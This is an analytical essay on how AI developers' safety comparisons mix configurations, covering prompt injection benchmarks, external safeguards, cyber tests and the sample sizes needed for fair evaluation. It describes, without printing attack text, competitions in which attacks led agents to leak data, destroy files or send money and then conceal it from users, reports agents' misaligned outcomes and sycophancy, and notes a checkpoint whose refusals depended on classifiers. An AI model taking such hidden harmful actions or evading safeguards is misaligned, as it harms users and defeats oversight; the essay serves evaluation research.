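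*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. By the same calculation, about 84% of Opus 4.8's work would have to get past its safeguards to match that score, raising the threshold further. The comparison across the two reports is rough, because GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in the first and 24% in the second.

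The joint assessment also ran the models in a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of 10 attempts. The most capable American models, tested without external safeguards, reached step 28.5 on average. Their lead reflects a real difference in capability, but their public versions have safeguards that were absent from these tests. UK AISI planned to wait until Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3's weights before including it in its own series of tests on open models.

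### Hosting is a setting too

Evaluators who run a model themselves make choices that a developer's customers never see. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with its weights stored at lower numerical precision because Z.ai seemed to serve its own users that way. It followed Z.ai's recommendations for the system prompt, temperature and maximum thinking. On mathematics, it used a prompt from Z.ai that specified the answer format, and scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt.

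To check its setup, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics competition. CAISI (2026) had made a similar check for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Matching the developer's scores makes a serious hosting error unlikely, but both checks measure capability, so a change that made the model refuse slightly more or less often could go unnoticed.

CAISI warns that testing Z.ai's or DeepSeek's models through the developers' own APIs, or through another company that hosts them, might give different results, especially for safety. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measured commercial services for open-weight models in late 2025 and found large differences in speed, the length of text they accept and how they report errors. It didn't measure safety, but if a test harness counts errors as refusals, the same model would get a higher harmless response rate on a host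 that returns more errors.

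## How launch claims mix configurations

Many published comparisons come from companies that, unlike CAISI and UK AISI, sell some of the models they test. A company launching a model knows every setting of its own product but only some of its rivals' settings, so a chart that ranks several companies' models can compare them in different configurations.

### The prompt injection ranking for Opus 5

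Anthropic compared Opus 5 with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on a prompt injection benchmark that Gray Swan built with UK AISI, CAISI and several AI developers. The attacks came from a competition in which participants tried to make agents do something irreversible, such as leak private data, destroy files or send money. The 28 scenarios covered coding, computer use and other tools. Anthropic removed duplicates and selected 1,130 attacks that transferred well between the target models.

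The score is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts. Every model ran with extended thinking.

| Model | Safeguards in the test | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | None added | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | None added | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None added | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None added | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Unknown | 16.5% |
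| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unknown | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Unknown | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Unknown | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Unknown | 43.9% |

Anthropic calls Opus 5 the most robust model evaluated. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is larger with a single attempt, at 0.2% compared with 3.1%.

The lead may rest on a small number of scenarios. OpenAI, which used a later edition of the benchmark, explains that the score is an average across scenarios. If the July edition works the same way, each of the 28 scenarios can add at most 3.6 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's 20.0% then requires successful attacks in at least six scenarios, while Opus 5's results could come from just one. Suppose 5.6% of the attacks in one scenario worked against Opus 5 and none worked elsewhere. The averages would be

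one attempt: 5.6% ÷ 28 = 0.2%

15 attempts: [1 − (1 − 0.056)^15] ÷ 28 = 2.1%

These almost match the published figures. With about 40 attacks per scenario, 5.6% is about two attacks, so the order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 could easily be due to chance. The gap between Claude and the other companies' models is much harder to explain by chance.

### Which way each difference pushes

Anthropic ran its own models without added safeguards and its rivals' models on public endpoints, which "may or may not include additional safeguards". Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol's endpoint had a filter that stopped a share f of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The core model's success rate for one attempt would then be

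3.1% ÷ (1 − f)

If no filter was running, the core model's rate is 3.1%. If a filter stopped 70% of successful attacks, roughly what Anthropic's probes did for three of its models in the coding test, the core model's rate is 10.3%. Unknown filters on rivals' models would therefore make Claude's lead look smaller than the real difference between the core models. The exception is a filter that passes flagged requests to a weaker model, which can make a system easier to attack, as Fable 5.1's did in the coding test.

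A company that buys these models through their APIs can mostly rely on the comparison, because it would get the rivals' endpoints as Anthropic tested them and Claude without Anthropic's prompt injection probes.

The choice of attacks could shift the comparison in either direction. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier competition on which the benchmark builds. In that competition, 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, including three Claude 4.5 models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked 44–81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5.

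Attacks found against strong models transfer best, so selecting for transfer tends to favour attacks found against the strongest targets. If the new round's targets included Claude models, the benchmark would contain many attacks aimed at Claude's weaknesses and would understate Claude's lead. But an attack that works on several weak models and not on Claude can also count as transferable, and including such attacks would overstate the lead.

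Gray Swan also gave participating developers the data on attacks against their own models. A developer can train its next model on this data, which would make that model look better against similar attacks than against new ones. Anthropic proposed the earlier competition and commented on its design, but OpenAI, Meta, UK AISI and CAISI also gave feedback on the published results.

Anthropic's chart caption marks Gemini 3.1 Pro as not directly comparable because competitors had attacked it directly, so the benchmark includes attacks tailored to it. The earlier competition gives a sense of how much this can matter. Opus 4.5 fell to 2.5% of the replayed attacks, or about 67. At least half of the 44 attacks that had originally worked against it worked again, so they made up at least a third of the 67. Without them, its rate would have been 1.7% or lower. Anthropic's text nevertheless states that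 Opus 5 outperformed all non-Claude models on the benchmark, a group that includes Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Replaying attacks can also change a ranking. When people attacked the models directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the most vulnerable, with 8.5% of attacks succeeding. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the collected attacks, a larger share succeeded against Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%) than against Gemini (45%).

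The definition of success matters as well. In most scenarios of the earlier competition, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then hid it from the user in its final message. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and passed the second check in about 53% of those, which gives the 8.5%. Opus 4.5's success rate was 0.5%, and it passed the second check only 24% of the time, so it must have taken the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini's rate is 17 times Opus 4.5's by the competition's measure and about 8 times by harmful actions alone. (This is approximate, because nine of the 41 scenarios used only one of the two checks.)

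Anthropic doesn't specify whether the newer benchmark keeps the concealment rule. If it does, a model that admits what it has done scores better. Admitting it helps a user who can still undo the damage, but the new scenarios involve irreversible actions.

The reasoning settings differ less than the safeguards do, though models using "extended thinking" can still think for different amounts. In the earlier competition, most models ran with thinking off, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 ran with it on. The best and worst models in that ranking therefore had different settings. Dziemian and colleagues tested only Kimi K2 both ways, and replayed attacks worked on it 30% of the time with thinking and 35% without. If participants in the new round also attacked models with thinking off, their attacks may have been less effective against the thinking models in Anthropic's chart, and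 the size of this effect could vary by model.

The attacks were also fixed before Opus 5 faced them. In September, Gray Swan's stronger Shade attacker succeeded far more often against Opus 5 than against Sonnet 5 when both ran without probes, the reverse of their order on this benchmark. The evidence therefore supports a narrow version of Anthropic's claim, that on this set of attacks Opus 5 without added safeguards was much harder to hijack than the public versions of its rivals. The unknown safeguards probably don't explain its lead, but the evidence doesn't show that Opus 5 would keep that lead against someone who attacked each model directly.

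### From the system card to the headlines

The executive summary of Anthropic's card compares Opus 5's prompt injection results only with those of Opus 4.8. The Decoder made the same comparison, reporting that the success rate after 15 attempts in "a general prompt injection test" fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The comparison is sound because both models ran without safeguards, though that sentence doesn't mention this. The article also ranks Opus 5 first on the Gray Swan benchmark, but that ranking depends on results from rival models whose safeguards are unknown.

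Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet", as quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*. In the card, Anthropic claims only that Opus 5 is its most robust *Opus-class* model. Sonnet 5, which is outside that class, resisted attacks better than Opus 5 in both the coding and browser tests when neither model had safeguards.

Cherny added that a well-aligned model, probes and auto mode in Claude Code together bring the attack success rate to about zero. The zero in the card comes from the browser test, which ran in Claude Cowork. The coding test had probes but no auto mode, and attacks still succeeded in 4 of 40 scenarios. The success rate per attempt was 0.18%, so "about zero" is a fair description of a single attempt but not of an attacker's chances over 200 tries.

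Earlier launches produced similar claims. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Opus 4.5 led an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, but strong attacks still succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with 100. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. Even if these claims are all true, a buyer would still not know how the models compare against new attacks.

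### One model, two scores

OpenAI used a larger set of the competition's attacks, 1,810 from two rounds, when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported 20.0% for Sol. The different attacks probably explain much of the difference, but the model version or the reasoning effort might also have differed. OpenAI warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions of those models.

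Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% come from different sets of attacks. If the larger set raised Opus 5's rate in the same proportion as Sol's, Opus 5 would score 2.7%, still well below Astra. The safeguards differ too. OpenAI tested a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" of Astra but didn't specify which safeguards were enabled or whether Sol had them. If Sol ran without them, part of the fall from Sol's 27.0% to Astra's 8.5% comes from the safeguards rather than the new model.

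OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests rank OpenAI's models in opposite orders. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that when malicious instructions reached the models through outside content, attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. In Anthropic's chart, Sol is the most robust of the three and Luna the least. The two tests used different attackers, and the results don't show which test is closer to a real attack.

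The size of Astra's improvement also depends on the test. In OpenAI's internal test, the attack success rate fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra, a factor of 18. On Gray Swan's benchmark, it fell by a factor of about three. The tests count attempts differently, so the factors aren't strictly comparable. But OpenAI bases its internal test on GPT-Red, the automated attacker it trains its models against, so its models should do better on that test than against unfamiliar kinds of attacker.

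### OpenAI's comparison of computer-use agents

The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, also compares models from different companies. OpenAI gave agents computer tasks chosen because they elicit misbehavior, then counted the unintended outcomes. To make the comparison fair, it used a generic harness built on tools available in both its own API and Anthropic's, without the protections it normally adds for Codex and ChatGPT Work users. One of those protections is Auto-review, which uses a second model to check risky commands and can block them.

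| Model | Misaligned outcomes, no added protections | Misaligned outcomes, with Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | not tested |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |

OpenAI compares all the companies' models without protections, and GPT-5.6 Sol comes last. An advertisement could instead present Sol as the safer model by setting its 4.3% with Auto-review beside Fable 5.1's unprotected 9.5%.

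Astra's lead over Sol shrinks from 19.6 points without protections to 2.5 points with Auto-review. In a similar test in the system card, the lead also shrank when the agent was given OpenAI's confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tells it when to stop and ask for the user's approval. Without the policy, the rate was 18.8% for Sol and 3.4% for Astra. With it, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Because users get this policy by default, the smaller gap is closer to what customers would have noticed when they switched models.

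Three other things could have affected the comparison with Claude. OpenAI wrote the test, so it defined the unintended outcomes that count as failures. If it chose tasks on which its earlier models had failed, that would raise Sol's failure rate but not Claude's. OpenAI also reports each score as "the maximum at any effort", which is ambiguous when a lower score is better. On a test with planted targets that a well-behaved model should leave alone, the post gives Sol a failure rate of 48.2%, but the system card gives 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort. If "maximum" meant the worst result at any effort level, the post's figure should have been at least 55.4%, unless the two runs differed in some other way.

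The post calls Astra the world's "most intelligent and aligned model". Only one of the six rows in its alignment table, a computer-use test, includes figures for Claude, and none includes figures for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The other rows compare Astra with Sol or give a score for Astra alone, so the worldwide claim rests on that one test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a more modest claim in an interview reported in Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*, calling Astra the company's "most aligned model ever".

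### The settings behind four claims

The table lists the settings for two claims from each company's launch documents.

| | Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | Opus 5, browser test | GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan benchmark | GPT-6 Astra, computer use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Most robust model evaluated | No attack succeeded | More robust than GPT-5.6 Sol | Fewer misaligned outcomes than any other frontier model tested |
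| Snapshot | Final | Final | "Safeguards-enabled checkpoint" | Run in OpenAI's research environment or through its API |
| System prompt | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No confirmation policy |
| Reasoning setting | Thinking on, effort not stated | Thinking on and off, effort not stated | Not stated | "Maximum at any effort" |
| Safeguards | None added | Auto mode | On, type not stated | No Auto-review |
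| Surface | Gray Swan's scenarios | Claude Cowork | Gray Swan's scenarios | Generic computer-use harness |
| Comparison models | Other Claude models, GPT-5.5, three GPT-5.6 models, Muse Spark and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Other Claude models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 5 |
| Their settings | Thinking on; rivals on public endpoints with unknown safeguards | Same as Opus 5 | Safeguards not stated | Same harness, no added protections |

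Google and Meta have disclosed less about prompt injection. VentureBeat reports that Google called Gemini 3 its "most secure model yet" and described improvements over earlier models without giving absolute rates. In June 2026, VentureBeat compared what the four developers published and found that Meta had no system card for a closed model. Meta did publish a 1.75% attack success rate for its guardrail software on a public benchmark, but VentureBeat points out that this figure measures the guardrails, not a model in a product.

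### Common ways to mix configurations

Some launch claims report the core model's score as the product's. For example, Anthropic applied Mythos 5's agentic safety results to Fable 5, which passed many requests to Opus 4.8 instead of answering them itself.

A product's score can also hide a weakness in its underlying model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of one model checkpoint under several safeguard configurations. One test asked for help evading the screening for dangerous biological orders. The versions with production safeguards refused every time, but an early version with the biological classifiers off rarely refused. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. Someone who tested only the production versions would have seen every request refused both before and after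 the update, and would have missed that the earlier refusals depended on the classifiers.

Most launch claims compare a model only with its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as more robust, better aligned and safer in high-risk situations than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it names no other company's model. Such comparisons are easier to run at matched settings, but they can still favour the newer model. For one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI used prompts that attackers had designed to beat earlier GPT models, and it acknowledges that lower scores for those models are therefore to be expected. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. This checks whether Astra had merely learned to resist one attacker, but it doesn't remove the older models' disadvantage.

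Launch claims can also treat resistance to known attacks as evidence of resistance to new or persistent ones. VentureBeat reports that the testing company Promptfoo measured jailbreak success against GPT-5.2 at 4.3% at first and 78.5% over many-turn conversations, and that OpenAI's system card had no equivalent figure. OpenAI did test Astra against attackers that adapt over several turns, and it reports results for a range of limits on the number of attempts. Anthropic stopped using an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

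An overall score can also hide differences between surfaces. In the earlier Gray Swan competition, attackers succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro at a rate of 16.2% in computer use and 8.9% in tool use. The rates for Opus 4.5 were 1.1% and 0.6%. Three of the 13 models, including DeepSeek V3.1, couldn't process images and skipped the computer-use scenarios, so their overall rates cover 29 scenarios while the other models' cover up to 37. Dziemian and colleagues note that Gemini would still rank last without computer use, but by a much smaller margin.

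### What developers can control

A developer usually can't switch off a rival's safeguards. Anthropic could turn off its own probes, but it could only send requests to OpenAI's endpoint and record the responses. For the earlier competition, Gray Swan, an independent organiser, asked vendors that filter API traffic by default to turn the filters off, so the results came closer to comparing core models. Developers cooperated with the organisers, but they are unlikely to do the same for a competitor preparing a launch.

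OpenAI tested Claude Fable 5.1 on HealthBench Professional, which measures the quality and safety of answers to clinicians. When Anthropic's API refused a request, OpenAI used an answer from Opus 5 instead. The 58.1% it published for Fable 5.1 is therefore partly a score for Opus 5, which got 56.4% on its own. OpenAI disclosed the substitution in a footnote.

Developers often print such warnings, even when leaving them out would make their model look better. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) presents results from 85 recorded coding and personal-assistant tasks, in which Gray Swan's Shade attacker inserted malicious instructions partway through. The report warns that replaying a recorded task on a different model can produce unexpected behaviour, and that Shade trained against Claude models. Attacks tuned to Claude will probably work less well on Beam, so a comparison between Claude and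 Beam would be biased in Beam's favour.

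## Which configuration a fair comparison should test

Warnings like Beam's let a reader see how two sets of results differ. The reader still has to work out which configuration would have been the right one to test, and that depends on the question. Most safety comparisons try to answer one of these four:

| Question | Configuration to test |
|---|---|
| Which model has the safer tendencies? | Core models at matched settings |
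| Which product is safer for its users? | Deployed systems at default settings, on the same kind of surface |
| What could a determined attacker get? | The weakest route the attacker can reach |
| What if the safeguards fail? | Safeguards off |

In Cantor and colleagues' tests on suicide, Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked far safer in the app than on the API. A comparison should therefore test the app if it is meant for parents, and the API if it is meant for people worried about misuse.

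### Which model has the safer tendencies?

A model's tendencies come from its training and carry over into every product built on it. A company planning several products and a researcher comparing training methods both want to measure those tendencies without the effect of a filter that the developer could change next month. UK AISI took this approach when it tested Opus 5 and four other Claude models for sabotage.

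A model may not have a single tendency that holds across settings. *Safety Under Scaffolding* compared direct API calls with three scaffolds, including map-reduce, which splits a question among several copies of the model. On a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safe rate by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points on the same questions. The gap between the two models therefore moved by 35.6 points.

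Part of the reason was that the map-reduce scaffold dropped the multiple-choice options from most of the pieces, so the copies answered open-ended questions. In a separate experiment, changing otherwise identical questions from multiple choice to open-ended moved safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. That range includes the effect of the scoring method, because an AI judge scored the open-ended answers and a program extracted the multiple-choice ones.

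The other two scaffolds changed the average safe rate by only 0.8 points, well inside the 2-point margin that the study set in advance for calling two arrangements equivalent. So tendencies often carry over from one setting to another, but a tester can't assume they will for a particular pair of models. Testing at two or three matched settings is a reasonable precaution. If one model leads in all of them, it probably has safer tendencies. If the order flips, neither model can be called safer in general.

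### Which product is safer for its users?

Testing products at their default settings gives developers credit for protecting users when they make up for a weak model with a good system prompt and good filters. Evaluators should still compare products of the same kind, such as one consumer app with another. Steel and colleagues tested apps in this way, and Artificial Analysis took a similar view of capability when it counted Opus 4.8's fallback answers in Fable 5's score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* also argues that evaluators should report what developers can count on in practice as well as a model's peak score.

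*HarnessSafe* (2026) applies the idea to agents. It scored seven agent products on attacks that spread through things an agent keeps or shares, such as its memory, installed skills and session summaries. OpenAI's Codex CLI had the highest overall score, 62.3, followed by Claude Code with 58.7, and Kimi Code had the lowest, 43.3. Codex led in five of the seven categories but came last on skills, with 47.0 against Claude Code's 70.0, so a company whose staff install many outside skills might sensibly choose Claude Code. One category that Codex led had only six test cases. Two products also had compatibility problems in some categories, and *HarnessSafe* warns against treating those results as evidence of safety, because an agent that can't load a poisoned skill hasn't shown that it would resist one.

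Product scores go out of date. They show a buyer that one app did better, but not whether its lead comes from the model, the prompt or a filter, or whether it will last through the next update. A product can also score well by refusing too much, as Meta AI's app may have done in Steel and colleagues' tests, so the comparison needs to measure how often each product refuses harmless requests.

### What could a determined attacker get?

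Someone who wants dangerous help will look for the weakest route and try many times, so an average success rate across routes doesn't reflect what they could achieve. The useful figure is the highest success rate on any available route within a stated number of attempts. Anthropic's tests of cyber safeguards came close to this approach.

However, testers can't be sure they have found the weakest route. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) treats the results of such tests as a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks. Comparing two lower bounds is fair only if the testers tried equally hard on both models. They should give each model the same attack budget and develop attacks against it, rather than only reusing attacks developed against another model.

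Choosing the worst of several noisy scores makes a model look weaker than it is, just as choosing its best reasoning setting makes it look safer than it is. Testing the chosen route or setting again with a fresh set of attacks corrects both errors.

An attacker can also switch to another company's model. If a capable open model is free to download, a leak in the safeguards of an equally capable closed model gives them little extra. Regulators therefore often care about *uplift*, the extra ability a person gains from using the model. Methods for measuring uplift are still being developed. NIST, the US standards agency, published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) as a draft for comment on 24 November.

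### What if the safeguards fail?

Safeguards can fail when attackers steal weights, insiders misuse access, or engineers misconfigure filters. Testing with safeguards off shows how much damage could follow. CAISI tested this way when it measured the cyber capabilities of American models. The tester should use the core model if assuming that only the classifiers fail, and a helpful-only model if assuming that the trained refusals fail too.

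A comparison made only in this way will usually make the more capable model look more dangerous, even if its developer has built much better protection. It also treats a rare failure as if it were certain. A reader who has scores with and without safeguards can allow for both:

expected help to an attacker = (1 − q) × help with safeguards on + q × help with safeguards off

Here q is the chance that the safeguards fail. Suppose model A scores 2 out of 100 with safeguards and 60 without, and model B scores 5 and 30. The two are equal when

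2(1 − q) + 60q = 5(1 − q) + 30q

or q = 9%. If the safeguards fail less often than that, A is safer, and if they fail more often, B is. Nobody knows q precisely, and the two companies' safeguards may fail at different rates. But with both scores a reader can at least judge whether 9% seems high or low.

### A version nobody can use, or a moving target

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that testing Fable 5 without its classifiers measures a version the public can't use, while scores with the classifiers can become outdated because Anthropic can retune them at any time.

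Scores without classifiers don't show what the public can use, but this doesn't matter to readers asking about a model's tendencies or what happens if its safeguards fail. These scores also stay valid longer, because the weights of a named snapshot don't change, so they are the better basis for tracking progress over several years.

Scores are hard to keep current. Fable 5's launch score on GPQA Diamond went out of date within months. System prompts and model routers also change, but a score is still useful if readers know when it was measured. Evaluators can date each score, keep the test ready and run it again after a change.

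Testers can keep a score measured with safeguards on up to date only if they know when the safeguards change. Developers already name their model snapshots, and they could give each set of safeguards a version number without revealing how the safeguards work. Until they do, such a score is most useful soon after the test, and readers should check whether the developer has announced changes since.

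### The case for reporting both

FAR.AI, the AI safety research organisation where Bowen and colleagues work, proposes that companies report results for both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation models. It defines a *pre-mitigation* model as one that refuses nothing, and testing it measures dangerous capability. A company that trains refusal and helpfulness together has no such version, so it would have to build a helpful-only model for the test. A *post-mitigation* model has refusal training, filters or both, and testing it measures whether those protections work.

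They argue that the two results together point to decisions that neither supports alone:

| | Refuses dangerous requests | Often complies with them |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Probably safe through an API and as open weights | May be safe to release, but needs better protections before a more capable successor |
| Dangerous capability found | May be safe through a restricted API, if the company protects the weights | Needs stronger protections before any release |

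To sort models into these boxes, Bowen and colleagues used example thresholds of 60% accuracy on weapons-related chemistry questions and 20% compliance with dangerous requests, both of which they call arbitrary. They tested models from 2024, so the results are out of date but still show how the method works. GPT-4o answered 70–75% of the chemistry questions correctly and complied with 50% of the dangerous requests, which put it in the worst box. OpenAI's o1 did as well on the chemistry questions but complied far less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell below both thresholds.

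Raising the accuracy threshold to 80% would move GPT-4o and o1 out of the dangerous row. The compliance results were also fragile, because they came from only 39 requests. A model that complied with 5 (13%) would have crossed the 20% threshold by complying with three more. Bowen and colleagues had no pre-mitigation models, so they estimated capability from multiple-choice questions that the public versions almost never refused.

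Some critics say that one good argument for safety is enough, so a model's refusal rate doesn't matter if it can't help build a weapon, and its knowledge doesn't matter if it reliably refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that testing both helps companies plan for later models and for safeguard failures. This is convincing for a capable model that refuses, since jailbreaks are common. It is weaker for a model that lacks the capability, because its refusal rate may be a poor guide to how a stronger successor with new training and filters would behave.

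Other critics doubt capability tests because a better prompt or tool might reveal abilities that testers missed. Bowen and colleagues accept this and recommend treating the results as lower bounds and leaving a margin for error. They also accept that their proposal covers misuse and does little to detect a model that deceives its developers. They acknowledge that building a helpful-only version creates a target for theft, and they would restrict access to it.

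Publishing detailed scores could show attackers which model is most worth breaking into. The proposal therefore allows companies to state publicly only whether a model has crossed a threshold and to give the details to government institutes. This is sensible for security but makes models harder to compare, because two models below the threshold could have very different scores and two companies could set the threshold in different places.

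The proposal also leaves out the core model. Scores for only a helpful-only model and a finished product wouldn't have shown that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra relied on its classifiers for refusals on one biology test, as SecureBio found. For layered products, it is better to score the core model as well.

Reporting has improved since the proposal. In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 system card gave detailed results for both stages. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the finished model, and Anthropic's reporting on Claude 3 and 3.5 covered only a "low-refusal" version. Anthropic now publishes several tests with and without safeguards, and CAISI has tested unguarded versions of American models.

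### A crossed design

A tester can answer several questions at once by *crossing* the settings, which means testing every combination. Testing two models with and without a shared system prompt, with thinking on and off, and with external safeguards on and off takes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, or cells. The results would supply the missing third score needed to split a gap into a model difference and a configuration effect, and would show whether one setting changes the effect of another.

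An outsider can't run all 16 cells. The table shows who could run them for Opus 5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Each row covers four cells because both models run with and without the shared prompt.

| Thinking | External safeguards | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | Anyone | Anyone |
| Off | On | Anyone | Not offered |
| On | Off | Needs Anthropic's help | Needs OpenAI's help |
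| Off | Off | Needs Anthropic's help | Not offered |

Four of the 16 cells don't exist, testers need a developer's help with six, and anyone can test the other six. Neither developer could complete the design alone, because neither can switch off the other's safeguards. A government institute or an independent tester would need both companies to cooperate.

The design doesn't cover consumer apps, where the company sets the system prompt and often the reasoning setting. To find out which app is safer, a tester should add one configuration for each app as the company ships it.

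### How many conversations it takes

The child safety scores on the API, 86% for Opus 5 and 89% for Opus 4.8, are a realistic example of a gap that a tester might want to confirm. The usual aims are 5% significance, which means finding a difference that doesn't exist one time in 20, and 80% power, which means finding a real difference four times in five. The number of conversations each model needs is then

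n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.86 × 0.14 + 0.89 × 0.11) ÷ 0.03²

≈ 1,900

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. To detect a gap of this size separately under every configuration, each of the 16 cells needs 1,900 conversations, or about 30,000 in total. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes this kind of calculation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a more general formula that allows for several answers to each question. The formula can also give the smallest gap that a given test could detect.

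Published tests are usually much smaller. If Anthropic's margins on those two scores are 95% intervals, each score comes from roughly 300 to 400 conversations. A test of that size would detect a real 3-point gap only about one time in five. Anthropic's election test had 120 conversations per model, enough to distinguish a score of 91% from one of about 78%.

Cost often limits what a comparison can test. Gupta and Tanwisuth collected 2.4 million responses to their system prompts but could afford only 28 to 30 requests per prompt for the three frontier models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* scored 60,112 responses across six models, four arrangements and four benchmarks. That averages about 630 responses for each combination of model, arrangement and benchmark, enough to distinguish a score of 86% from one of 91%.

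Small gaps in capability rankings can also be due to chance. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined seven pairs of small open models whose leaderboard scores were within 2 points of each other. Six of the gaps could be chance according to all four statistical tests used. For the seventh, the tests gave different results, with p-values of 0.049 and 0.054 on either side of the usual 0.05 cut-off.

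The figure of 1,900 assumes that the conversations are independent, and they rarely are. Conversations that start from the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. With k scenarios, m conversations in each and a correlation r between conversations in the same scenario, the test is worth only

k × m ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

independent conversations. With 100 scenarios, 19 conversations in each and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,900 conversations are worth about 680. Running more of them helps less and less, because 100 scenarios with that correlation can never be worth more than 1,000 independent conversations. The tester has to write more scenarios.

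Making many comparisons further increases the number of conversations needed. The 16 cells allow eight comparisons between the two models, one for each configuration. If the models were identical and the comparisons independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 34%. *evalci* can apply Holm's correction, which sets a stricter standard for the strongest results. Planning for its strictest step, which divides the 5% significance threshold by eight, would take about 3,100 conversations per cell, or 50,000 in total.

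### What to cut first

Testing both models on the same scenarios reduces the number of conversations needed, with almost no extra work. A hard scenario then lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this *paired* comparison as a general practice. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, each cell needs about 960 conversations instead of 1,900. The saving may be smaller in long conversations, because the simulated user reacts to each model's replies and the two conversations diverge. With a correlation of 0.2, each cell still needs about 1,500.

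The first configurations to drop are those with thinking off, because Astra doesn't offer that setting and claude.ai always runs Opus 5 with thinking on. In Anthropic's injection tests, thinking also changed Opus 5's results much less than safeguards did. Companies that turn thinking off on the API do need to test that configuration, since Opus 4.8's results changed a lot with the thinking setting, but they can run those tests separately.

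The tester should then keep only the cells relevant to the question. Someone asking about a model's tendencies can drop the cells with safeguards on.

| Design | Cells | Conversations per cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 16 | 1,900 | about 30,000 |
| Same scenarios for both models | 16 | 960 | about 15,000 |
| Thinking on only | 8 | 960 | about 7,700 |
| Thinking on, safeguards off | 4 | 960 | about 3,800 |

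A tester who still can't run enough conversations should test for a larger gap. Distinguishing 86% from 91% takes about 640 conversations per cell, even without pairing.

Crossing the settings tests whether the difference between models changes with the configuration, and an average pooled across cells can't show this. For example, it would not show that Fable 5 moved from last on the API to first on claude.ai in the self-harm tests. If the difference were the same under every configuration, about 240 conversations per cell would be enough to measure its average across the full design.

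### The grader can outweigh the sample

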